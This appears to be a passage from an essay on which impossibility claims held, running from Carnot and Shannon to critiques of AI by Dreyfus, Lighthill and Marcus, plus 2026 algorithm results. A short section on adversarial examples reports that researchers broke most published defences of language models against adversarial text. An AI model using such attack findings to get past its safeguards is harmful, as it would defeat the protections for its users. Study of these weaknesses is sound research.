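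The failure of one proof method doesn't show that a task is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith show that the usual proof of reliable learning fails when the data change, but a model can work without a proof that it will. Rapaport finds a similar gap in their book, where they often say that no "known" or "existing" kind of mathematics can model complex systems and then conclude that none ever will. It would also be a mistake to conclude that a task is possible because a proof of its impossibility fails. Guerzhoy avoids this mistake when he finds a flaw in the intractability proof. He says only that its conclusion remains unproved, not that human-level AI is feasible.

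## Which impossibility claims in science and engineering held, and why?

Scientists argued about what was impossible long before computers existed, and many of those arguments are now settled. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke drew a rule from them in *Hazards of Prophecy* (1962). When a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, but when he says that it is impossible, "he is very probably wrong".

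Clarke blamed two kinds of error. In a failure of nerve, critics have all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, critics reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

### Is Clarke's sample fair?

Clarke's rule has the same weakness as a website of failed AI predictions, because he set out to collect mistakes. He mentions one impossibility claim that held, remarking that the light bulb was no "wild-and-woolly dream like perpetual motion". But he doesn't count the experts who rejected perpetual motion as having been right.

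Some of Clarke's entries are also debatable. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the US scientific war effort, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union first flew a rocket with that range in 1957. Clarke treats Bush's claim as a failure of nerve, but twelve years could reasonably count as many.

In a 1935 book on space travel, P. E. Cleator, founder of the British Interplanetary Society, made an early version of the argument from the record by reminding readers that experts had once dismissed flight. The astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley replied in *Nature* that such an analogy "may be misleading" and called the whole scheme impracticable. Woolley was wrong about space travel but had a point about the analogy, since the inventor of a perpetual motion machine could also remind critics that experts had once dismissed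 flight.

Other examples would support the opposite rule. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines, or solutions to three ancient geometry problems: trisecting an angle, doubling a cube and squaring a circle. All three constructions are impossible with ruler and compass. Pierre Wantzel proved this for the angle and the cube in 1837, and Ferdinand Lindemann for the circle in 1882. Nothing on the Academy's list has turned out to be possible, but the list is as one-sided as Clarke's. We have to look at what each claim was based on to distinguish the claims that held from those that failed.

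### Four limits that held

**Perpetual motion.** One type of perpetual motion machine would create energy from nothing, which would violate the conservation of energy. A subtler type would take heat from the sea, say, and turn all of it into work. That would conserve energy but break the second law of thermodynamics. Sadi Carnot worked out what this means for engines in 1824. An engine takes in heat at a high temperature and has to release some of it at a lower one. In modern terms, the largest share it can turn into work is

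maximum efficiency = 1 − (*T*cold ÷ *T*hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If some engine did better, it could drive a perfect engine in reverse, as a refrigerator. Together they would move heat from a cold place to a hot one with no outside effort, which nobody has ever seen happen.

The best gas-fired power stations run their turbines at around 1,600 °C. Carnot's limit on efficiency at that temperature is about 84 percent, and the stations reach about 64 percent. Carnot wrongly believed that heat was a fluid, but his limit still held after physicists abandoned that theory, and Ludwig Boltzmann later explained the second law of thermodynamics through probability. The chance that 100 gas molecules will all be in the left half of a box at a given moment is about 1 in 10³⁰, and a thimbleful of air contains more than 10¹⁹ molecules. The law is therefore reliable because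 ordinary amounts of matter contain so many molecules, and brief exceptions do occur among a handful of them.

**Channel capacity.** In 1948 Claude Shannon proved how fast a noisy channel, such as a telephone line, can carry information with as few errors as one likes. For the simplest kind of noise the maximum is

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

A line with a bandwidth of 3,100 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise can carry about 30,900 bits a second. Suitable codes can make errors as rare as the user wants below that rate, but no code can do so above it.

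Shannon's proof didn't show how to build practical codes that come close to the limit. In 1993 engineers presented codes that needed about 17 percent more signal power than the theoretical minimum, and by 2001 researchers had simulated one that needed about 1 percent more. Telephone modems didn't beat the limit in the 1990s, though they seemed to when they jumped from 33,600 to 56,000 bits a second. Internet providers had connected their end of the line digitally, which removed a source of noise and so raised the capacity.

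A ruler and compass cannot trisect every angle. They can produce only lengths that come from whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. Trisecting a 60-degree angle requires a length *x*, the cosine of 20 degrees, that satisfies 8*x*³ − 6*x* − 1 = 0, and Wantzel showed that no combination of square roots solves such an equation. His proof assumes an unmarked ruler and an exact answer. Archimedes could trisect any angle with a ruler that had two marks on it, and some angles, such as 90 degrees, are easy to trisect even without marks.

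The halting problem is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. No program can solve it. If someone wrote a checker that could, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and running forever if it is "stops". The checker would be wrong about this program whatever it predicted, so no perfect checker can exist. Alan Turing proved a result of this kind in 1936, and Alonzo Church reached an equivalent one by a different route the same year. The proof rules out only checkers that always answer and are never wrong. Software companies use checkers that correctly judge many ordinary programs and return no answer for the rest.

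### Claims whose premises failed

The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers could measure the stars' distances and motions but "can never know anything of their chemical or mineralogical structure". He wrongly assumed that starlight carries no information about a star's composition. Each element absorbs and emits light at its own wavelengths, and by 1860, three years after Comte's death, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were using those wavelengths to identify elements in the Sun. Clarke excuses Comte on the grounds that nobody could have imagined the spectroscope. That seems too generous, since Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in sunlight two decades before Comte wrote, although nobody yet knew what they meant.

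Around the time of the Wright brothers' first flights, the astronomer Simon Newcomb declared that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practical flying machine. He allowed that a new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might change this. He wrongly assumed he had considered all the combinations of what was already known. Clarke says that Newcomb didn't understand aerodynamics, even though the basic facts were already in print.

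Two critics of space travel supported their claims with calculations that rested on bad assumptions. In 1926 A. W. Bickerton calculated that an object needs 15,180 calories per gram to escape the Earth, while nitroglycerine provides less than 1,500, and concluded that going to the Moon was "basically impossible". But a rocket burns most of its fuel near the Earth, so that fuel doesn't have to escape. In 1941 J. W. Campbell found that a return trip to the Moon would take a million tons of rocket for each pound of cargo. Clarke puts the correct figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell's arithmetic was correct, but he had assumed an inefficient route and an acceleration so low that the rocket would waste most of its fuel working against gravity.

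Even a valid proof by a great mathematician can have a bad premise. Quantum mechanics predicts only the probabilities of many measurement results, and some physicists hoped that unknown properties, called hidden variables, determine each result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no hidden-variable theory could match the predictions of quantum mechanics. He assumed that when one quantity is the sum of two others, its average value is the sum of their average values, even in imagined states where every quantity has a definite value.

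The rule fails for such states. Measuring an electron's spin along either of two perpendicular axes gives +1 or −1, in suitable units, so two definite values can add only to −2, 0 or 2, but measuring the sum directly gives √2 or −√2. Grete Hermann identified the unjustified premise in 1935, but few physicists noticed. David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952, and John Bell explained the fault again in 1966. Bell had also proved a narrower limit, which has held: no hidden-variable theory can reproduce all the quantum predictions if distant particles cannot instantly affect each other.

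### A limit that people got round

In 1873 Ernst Abbe worked out the smallest distance at which a microscope can separate two details:

smallest distance = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With green light and a very good lens, the resolution limit is a little under 200 nanometres, which is larger than many viruses. Hermann von Helmholtz independently derived a similar limit, and for a century better lenses brought microscopes closer to it.

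Abbe's formula applies when all the details of a sample emit light at once. In 2006 Eric Betzig and other researchers made fluorescent molecules light up a few at a time. Each molecule still appeared as a blur about 200 nanometres wide, but they could find the centre of an isolated blur much more precisely. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of photons, so 400 photons bring it down to roughly 10 nanometres. Plotting the centres over thousands of exposures gives a picture far sharper than Abbe's limit seemed to allow. The formula is still correct for each blur, but it no longer limits how much detail biologists can see.

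### Conjecture and proof in 2026

Two results from late 2026 show how much less secure an unproven limit is than a proven one. One concerns two problems in computer science. In 3SUM, the task is to determine whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. In all-pairs shortest paths, the task is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. After nobody had lowered either exponent for decades, researchers adopted the hypothesis that nobody could, and used it to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

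*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses in October, with running-time exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995 respectively. An internal Claude model had discovered the underlying algorithm, and Claude also verified the main results in Lean. The practical gain is negligible. Even without the algorithm's enormous overheads, *n* would have to reach about 10³⁷⁶ before the new exponent halved the number of steps for 3SUM. The narrower claim that nobody would solve these problems much faster in practice therefore still holds.

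The evidence for the hypotheses had been weak. Bill Gasarch's reasons for believing them, written down two years before he published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), were that many people had tried and failed to refute them and that, in his opinion, they were true. For the more famous conjecture that P and NP differ, he could also cite a theorem that a fast method for one problem would give fast methods for a vast class of others, but he had no comparable theorem for 3SUM.

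Researchers had proved lower bounds only for restricted kinds of algorithm. For example, a method that gets information about the numbers only by checking the signs of simple sums of three of them needs about *n*² checks. The new algorithm isn't of this kind. In 2019, other researchers had shown that far fewer checks are needed if each sum can include six numbers, which was a warning that the lower bound might not apply more widely.

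The long list of problems for which no one had found faster algorithms was also weaker evidence than it looked. Researchers had proved that many of these problems were equivalent, meaning that a faster algorithm for one would give faster algorithms for the others, so one algorithm sped up the whole group. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, calls the hardness results built on the two hypotheses "vacuous", although the proofs connecting the problems are still correct.

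By Clarke's definition, this looks like a failure of nerve. The algorithm adapts work from 1981 and 1982, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other formulas without success. It also avoids a bound that seems too obvious to question, by calculating only the entries it needs. Multiplying two tables of numbers to get a full *N*-by-*N* table must take at least *N*² steps, because there are *N*² entries to write down. By November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) had a different 3SUM algorithm, which *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* explains in full in about five pages.

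A third hypothesis was disproved in the same month. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a certain type of logical formula, and since 1999 many researchers had assumed that the time required grows exponentially with *n*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports OpenAI's disproof, which Anthropic soon followed with its own. Gasarch notes that of four conjectures he had believed, only the unique games conjecture turned out to be true.

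The other result concerns multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or tables of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls his colleagues' "extreme confidence" in that figure, though he saw no strong argument for it. The computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he wanted the exponent to be 2 "because it's beautiful".

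The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how OpenAI reached this result in two stages. In October it released a proof that 9/4 is achievable. Other researchers then showed that this type of argument could not give a lower exponent, but they did not rule out other methods. OpenAI's November proof shows that any method that calculates the entries exactly by arithmetic needs at least *n*^(9/4) ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions for *n* × *n* matrices, however many additions it uses. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is at least 500 million operations, five times the number of entries in the answer.

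The experts were too pessimistic about 3SUM and too optimistic about matrix multiplication, and they had no proof in either case. The second mistake also counts against the other half of Clarke's rule, that a distinguished scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, because the people who expected an exponent of 2 were distinguished scientists.

Stalled progress can also be a poor guide to the limit, as it was for the matrix multiplication exponent. From 1990 to early 2026, researchers lowered the exponent only from about 2.376 to the 2.371 recorded in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026). A different approach soon brought it down to 2.25, below the limit of about 2.37 that one would have inferred from the earlier trend.

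### Was mistaken pessimism ever justified?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, asked whether scientists had ever been wrong about a technological limit when even a smarter scientist could not have foreseen the error. For an example to count, the argument for the technology had to be weaker than the argument against it, given what was known at the time. He suggested excluding technologies that took more than about seventy years to arrive, because a prediction that holds for that long is hardly a mistake.

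Yudkowsky had two candidates. Enrico Fermi put the chance of nuclear weapons at about 10 percent, which may have been reasonable because every route to them seems to have depended on the Earth still having enough uranium-235. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun was only tens of millions of years old. Neither is quite what Yudkowsky was looking for, because Fermi didn't call nuclear weapons impossible and Kelvin's claim wasn't about a technology.

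Readers proposed several more:

- Geologists rejected continental drift when nobody had a plausible mechanism for it.
- Early astronomers argued that the Earth could not be moving, because the stars did not appear to shift as it moved. They had assumed that the stars were much closer than they are.
- The physicist Lev Landau calculated that the leading type of theory of quantum fields was a dead end. The reader who suggested this says that the calculation was correct but that Landau missed other possibilities.
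- Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that crystals one atom thick were unstable, until Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene in 2004.

Of the readers' examples, graphene best fits Yudkowsky's question. But another reader replied that the theory is right about large free-standing sheets, which readily scroll up, and that its users had forgotten that a sheet can be put on a backing. If so, a smarter scientist could have foreseen the error. The readers' other examples are about knowledge of nature rather than what people can build, so the question still lacks a clear example.

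### The marks of a well-grounded limit

The limits that held have several features in common. Their premises are explicit, so people can check whether a new device satisfies them. Those that concern machines give a number, which technology has approached but not passed. More than one person derived each limit, which is stronger evidence if they used different methods.

| Claim | Explicit premises | A number | Independent derivations | Practice approached the bound | Outcome |
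|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnot's efficiency limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Shannon's capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Trisection; halting problem | Yes | No | Yes | Does not apply | Held |
| Abbe's limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held, but people got round it |
| 3SUM hypothesis | It was itself an assumption | Yes | None | Yes | Refuted |
| Campbell's Moon rocket | Yes | Yes | Others got a far lower figure | No | Refuted |
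| Newcomb on flight | No | No | None | No | Refuted |

Trisection and the halting problem show that an impossibility claim with a proof doesn't need a number. Campbell's rocket shows that a number is weak evidence if other people's calculations contradict it. Agreement among scientists is a poor substitute for a derivation, since Clarke reports that they were almost unanimous in rejecting flight. The 3SUM hypothesis shows that a long period without progress is also weak evidence when nobody has derived the bound. The claim that neural networks cannot reason has no proof, derivation or number behind it, whereas the theorems about what a transformer can compute in one pass have explicit premises and a proof.

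Kelvin's estimate of the ages of the Sun and Earth is a hard test because it had most of the features of the claims that held, but was still wrong. He assumed that the Sun shines by slowly contracting under its own gravity. Using modern figures, this would release about 4 × 10⁴¹ joules. The Sun radiates about 4 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so it could have shone for about 10¹⁵ seconds, or 30 million years. Kelvin also calculated how long the Earth had taken to cool from a molten state, and the ranges of the two estimates overlapped. Both are actually about 4.6 billion years old.

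The two calculations were less independent than they seemed, because both assumed that there was no undiscovered source of heat. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, and radioactivity helps to warm the Earth. Derivations that share a doubtful premise count as only one piece of evidence. Kelvin's estimate also lacked the last mark, since geologists already had evidence of a much older Earth. In 1862 he had made an exception for unknown sources of heat, but in 1897, a year after Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity, he narrowed his estimate of the Earth's age to between 20 and 40 million years.

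## Which criticisms of AI methods turned out to be right?

Critics of AI methods have seldom offered a proof or a number, so most of their claims lack the marks of a well-grounded limit. Some of these claims were right anyway, usually about the method researchers were using at the time rather than about machines in general.

### Dreyfus and written rules

In the early 1960s most AI programs followed rules that people had written down. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that this approach would not extend to everyday life. Across the field he saw quick early success followed by stagnation. He considered machine translation the clearest failure, after US agencies had spent about $16 million on it. A much-praised chess program had also lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

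His explanation was that people use information in ways that explicit rules can't reproduce. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its jockey and its past races. But it may also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program would never finish checking all these possibilities, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. People keep them at the edge of their attention until one becomes relevant.

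Language raises a similar problem, because the meaning of each word depends on the meanings of the words around it. A program that must settle each meaning before it can settle the others gets stuck in a loop. People avoid this by leaving meanings vague until they need to be exact.

Dreyfus expected progress on rote association and on simple formal tasks such as logic, little progress on complex games, and none on everyday activities. Muehlhauser judges his critique "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and impressive in hindsight. He adds that AI researchers hardly responded to it at the time, and often misrepresented it when they did.

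Dreyfus's main mistake is in his wording. He often says that something is impossible for a "digital computer", which Muehlhauser takes to mean one programmed with explicit symbolic rules. That reading fits most of the argument, but Dreyfus also wrote that significant progress in the harder areas must await "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. Language models run on digital computers and handle ambiguous words using learned numbers instead of definitions.

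Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, revisited the fields that Dreyfus had described as stagnating. He concluded that neural networks now outperform people in games, translation and pattern recognition, but not in problem solving. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make that exception doubtful.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The British Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from other researchers. Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, which is how quickly the number of possible combinations grows as a program's store of knowledge grows. With 20 facts, there are about a million ways to choose which ones to use, and with 40 there are about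 a trillion. If a program has to try every selection, doubling the computer's speed lets it handle only one more fact in the same time.

Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when their designers built in a lot of human knowledge about a narrow subject. One example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He also reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect systems that could learn across a large body of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century, which turned out to be correct.

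Lighthill was also right about Terry Winograd's program, which could converse in English about blocks on a table and which many people found more exciting. He called it a triumph but predicted that the combinatorial explosion would prevent the same methods from working on a wider range of subjects, and nobody managed to extend them very far.

He was wrong about handwriting, which he said "appears completely out of reach" for machines. By the 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. His lesson about built-in human knowledge did not last either, since language models are general systems that get most of their knowledge from text.

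The psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected that Lighthill had misdescribed basic AI research by treating it mainly as a bridge between automation and the study of the brain. Sutherland said the research had its own aim, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. This is a fair objection to Lighthill's advice on what to fund, but it doesn't affect his explanation of why programs were failing. Lighthill's report damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

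### The warnings about expert systems

In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists. Some of them worked. By 1986 one that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year.

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, warned that expert systems were brittle, in that they were hard to extend and usually failed to recognise their own limits. His example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections and matched specialists when used as intended. The program had no concept of a patient or of death. If a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the disease long before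 the treatment ended.

Other researchers worried about the business side. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed a panel discussion from the year before. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which government projects collapse, every start-up fails and nobody can get money for AI, which some people were already calling the "AI Winter". Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought large companies would set up AI groups with barely trained staff, lose patience with them, and complain to the government. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State criticised the belief that 30,000 rules would succeed where fewer had failed.

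The criticisms of expert systems were largely right. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, writes that these systems proved brittle, unable to learn and expensive to maintain, and that research funding and commercial investment then fell sharply. None of the four best-known firms that specialised in them exists today. Senator adds that many of the programs did only a small part of a professional's job, so automating diagnosis, for example, saved doctors little time. The technology survived as a component of other software, such as databases.

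The critics still got some things wrong. Drew McDermott considered even a mild version of the AI winter he described unlikely. Another panellist, John McDermott, expected disappointed customers to become better informed rather than withdraw their support. John McCarthy was right that the programs lacked common sense, but he proposed to fix this by expressing common-sense knowledge in formal terms. The Cyc project, which Senator describes, was a long attempt to write down such knowledge for use in many fields. Machines eventually acquired much of it by training on ordinary text instead.

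### Marcus's ten limits

Marcus (2018) listed ten limits of deep learning, the method that replaced hand-written rules. Nine of the ten headings include the words "thus far", so those claims are about the networks of 2018, and later progress can't show that they were wrong.

Marcus attributed many of the limits to one cause, that networks do well on cases similar to their training examples and badly on others. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. They could copy new even numbers but failed on odd ones, for instance turning 15 into 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. Adding more layers didn't help.

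He gave few of the limits an exact test, so deciding how they stand in 2026 takes some judgement.

| Limit in 2018 | An example Marcus gave | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a lot of data | People learn a made-up word from one definition | Split: models can do this too, but their training needs far more text than a person ever reads |
| Learns superficially and transfers poorly | An Atari program failed when the paddle moved slightly | Split: one model handles many subjects, but changing a puzzle can still defeat it |
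| Has no natural way to handle nested structure | Sentences with clauses inside clauses | Overcome in practice |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Working out a character's intentions from dialogue | Largely overcome |
| Is not transparent | Billions of parameters without readable labels | Stands |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? | Largely overcome for knowledge found in text |
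| Cannot inherently tell causes from correlations | Children's height and vocabulary grow together | Split |
| Assumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season | Stands, though web search helps |
| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | A network mistook a plastic turtle for a rifle | Stands |
| Is difficult to engineer with | No guarantee that a system will work on new data | Stands |

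The limits that researchers have overcome concern what networks can do, while those that remain mostly concern whether people can understand, check or rely on the results. In Dave Goldblatt's tally of Marcus's later posts, the claims about hallucination similarly scored better than the claims that AI was hitting a wall.

Some criticisms were only partly right, such as Marcus's claim that deep learning needs large amounts of data. He said it lacked a way to learn from an explicit definition, such as that of "schmister", a sister aged between 10 and 21. A language model given that definition can now identify schmisters without further training. But by 2024 developers were training models on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times the number of words a child hears by the early teens.

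Marcus's criticism about nested structure relied on experiments by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who found in 2017 that the networks of the time failed when they had to combine familiar parts in new ways. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer that did about as well as people on a test of this ability. The transformer needed special training, so the 2017 finding was right about ordinary training at the time.

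The limit on inferring causation is only partly specific to deep learning. Given only a list of children's heights and vocabularies, no statistical method can establish whether one causes the other. Experiments or background knowledge can settle the question, and the text used to train language models contains a lot of background knowledge.

Marcus's longer-term predictions were wrong. He asked how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and whether to major in mathematics or neuroscience, and wrote, "No training set will tell us that." Chatbots trained on internet text now give sensible advice on both. He also thought common-sense problems were essentially outside the scope of deep learning and would need entirely different tools alongside it. Modern systems often include other tools, such as web search and proof checkers, but a language model can answer his question about the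 polyester salad without them.

His own paper suggests why this forecast failed. He wrote that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. A large share of everything people have written online turned out to be enough data that models could learn to handle many of his examples.

### Images that fool networks

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and other researchers found that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Marcus gave several later cases, including lightly defaced stop signs that networks misclassified as speed limit signs, and noted that researchers had found no robust solution after four years of work.

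In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why a network can ignore ordinary noise but be fooled by a deliberately designed change of the same size. A simple unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. If every weight has size *w* and an attacker changes each value by a tiny amount *e* in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by about 150,000 × *e* × *w*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the total by only about 390 × *e* × *w*.

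Language models have the same weakness, except that the attacker changes the text instead of the pixels. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers tested 12 published defences against such attacks and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. No general defence seems to have appeared since, so this criticism has held for 13 years. But it only applies when someone is trying to fool the system, and doesn't imply that networks perform badly in ordinary use.

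### Predicting how lives turn out

The Fragile Families study is a strong case for the critics because it tested many methods at once. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues published it in 2020. They used a survey that had followed several thousand American children from birth, and gave 160 teams almost 13,000 pieces of information per family, covering the years up to age nine. The teams could use any method to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen:

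score = 1 − (the model's squared errors ÷ squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A standard statistical model that used four pieces of information did almost as well.

In 2024 Lundberg, Salganik and others reported that interviews with 40 of the families suggested some reasons. Important events happened after the survey data ended, and the survey had not asked about others. There were also too few families for a program to learn rare patterns.

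For these reasons, the result applies only to similar data and outcomes. In 2023 researchers in Denmark trained a transformer on records covering millions of people, and it outperformed existing methods at predicting which adults would die within four years. This doesn't refute the 2020 finding, because death is a different outcome from grades or eviction. But the 2020 finding also doesn't prove that no one will ever predict grades or eviction well.

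### Hinton and the radiologists

Critics of Hinton's 2016 forecast that deep learning would outdo radiologists doubted an enthusiast's prediction, not AI itself. He called the outcome "completely obvious", though The New Republic quotes him adding that it "might be 10 years" instead of five. Few people seem to have objected at the event. Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that the other AI researchers on stage did not push back.

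The longer deadline arrived in 2026, and the profession is thriving. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives the average US radiologist's salary in 2025 as $571,000. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016. A trainee doctor in The New Republic said that such predictions had led some people to choose other careers, and described a severe shortage of radiologists and backlogs of months at some centres.

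Whether the software reads images better than a radiologist depends on the type of scan and the test. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 29 percent more breast cancers than ordinary screening, and radiologists had 44 percent fewer scans to read. Radiologists still made the final decisions, so the trial showed the value of using them and AI together. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* cautions that combining the strengths of people and machines is not straightforward.

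Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and overestimated the speed of change, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still thinks the direction was right and that AI makes radiologists more efficient and more accurate. Expert systems ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when they automated diagnosis but replaced little of a doctor's work. The doubters were therefore right that a radiologist's job involves more than image analysis and that change would be slower than Hinton predicted, but this does not show that any part of reading scans is beyond machines.

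### Do specific criticisms hold up better?

These cases suggest a rule that is only partly right: criticisms hold when they name a method, a mechanism and a period, and fail when critics extend them to all machines.

| Claim | Limited to a method? | Mechanism? | Period? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules cannot cover everyday situations (Dreyfus) | Yes | Yes | No | Held |
| Digital computers cannot cope with ambiguity (Dreyfus) | No | Yes | No | Refuted |
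| Rule-guided chess programs face a limit in principle (Dreyfus) | Yes | Yes | No | Refuted |
| No general learning systems with wide knowledge before 2001 (Lighthill) | No | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Machines can learn to recognise only a tiny spoken vocabulary (Lighthill) | Yes | Yes | No | Refuted |
| Expert systems without common sense are brittle (McCarthy) | Yes | Yes | No | Held |
| The networks of 2018 cannot draw open-ended inferences (Marcus) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
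| Deep learning has little to offer common-sense reasoning (Marcus) | Yes | Yes | No | Refuted |

Both claims that were limited to a stated period held, but only two of the other six did. This is partly because a time limit makes a claim weaker and so easier to satisfy. Lighthill's claim about general systems held even though it covered every method. Three of the six claims that named both a method and a mechanism were refuted, so a specific criticism can still fail. These eight claims can't give a base rate because they were chosen with the outcomes already known.

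For example, Dreyfus argued that a chess program that judges positions by rules would eventually get trapped in a loop as its definitions were refined. Such a program has to define concepts such as "danger". But danger depends on whether other pieces are defended, who is ahead and what might happen next, and some of those ideas depend on danger. He concluded that the program's limits were "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

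Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, avoided the loop by never defining danger fully. It gave rough scores to features of a position and examined about 200 million positions a second, so it usually found a threat by playing out the moves.

Lighthill made a similar mistake about speech. He thought the combinatorial explosion would limit machines that learn from many speakers to a vocabulary something like the ten digits. By 1997 shops were selling dictation software with vocabularies of tens of thousands of words. English words are made from only about 40 basic sounds, so a program can learn each sound once and reuse it in thousands of words.

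Dreyfus and Lighthill each identified a real obstacle, but it blocked only one way of doing the task. Dreyfus assumed that a program needs complete definitions, and Lighthill seems to have assumed that it would have to learn each word separately. The claims about expert systems and everyday rules held up because developers spent years adding rules to get around the problem, and the programs remained brittle.

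## Does knowledge that people cannot put into words limit automation?

The builders of expert systems needed specialists to explain how they made decisions, but specialists often couldn't. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had already described this problem, writing in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, points out that people who can ride a bicycle or swim usually can't explain how they keep their balance or stay afloat.

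Economists later used this observation to argue that automation has a limit. A programmer has to tell a computer what to do in every situation, so programmers can't automate a task if nobody can state its rules. The argument held for the software of its time, but machines that learn from examples don't need anyone to state the rules.

### Why people cannot state the rules

A cyclist feels the bicycle tilt while attending to the road. Polanyi argued that we know such details only by relying on them while we attend to something else, and that they lose their meaning when we focus on them alone. Concentrating harder therefore doesn't help experts much in putting what they know into words.

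Someone else may still be able to find the rule. A bicycle travelling at speed *v* and leaning at an angle θ stays balanced in a steady turn if

radius of the turn = *v*² ÷ (*g* × tan θ)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 18 km/h and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Cyclists steer roughly like this without knowing the formula, and an engineer could put it into a program. So a skill resists programming only if nobody at all can work out the rule. Polanyi also held that skills of this kind pass from master to apprentice by example, and examples turned out to work for machines too.

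### Routine and non-routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. A task is non-routine if people don't understand its rules well enough to write them in code. They class bookkeeping and repetitive assembly as routine, and legal writing, medical diagnosis and truck driving as non-routine. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and to make people more productive in non-routine problem-solving and communication.

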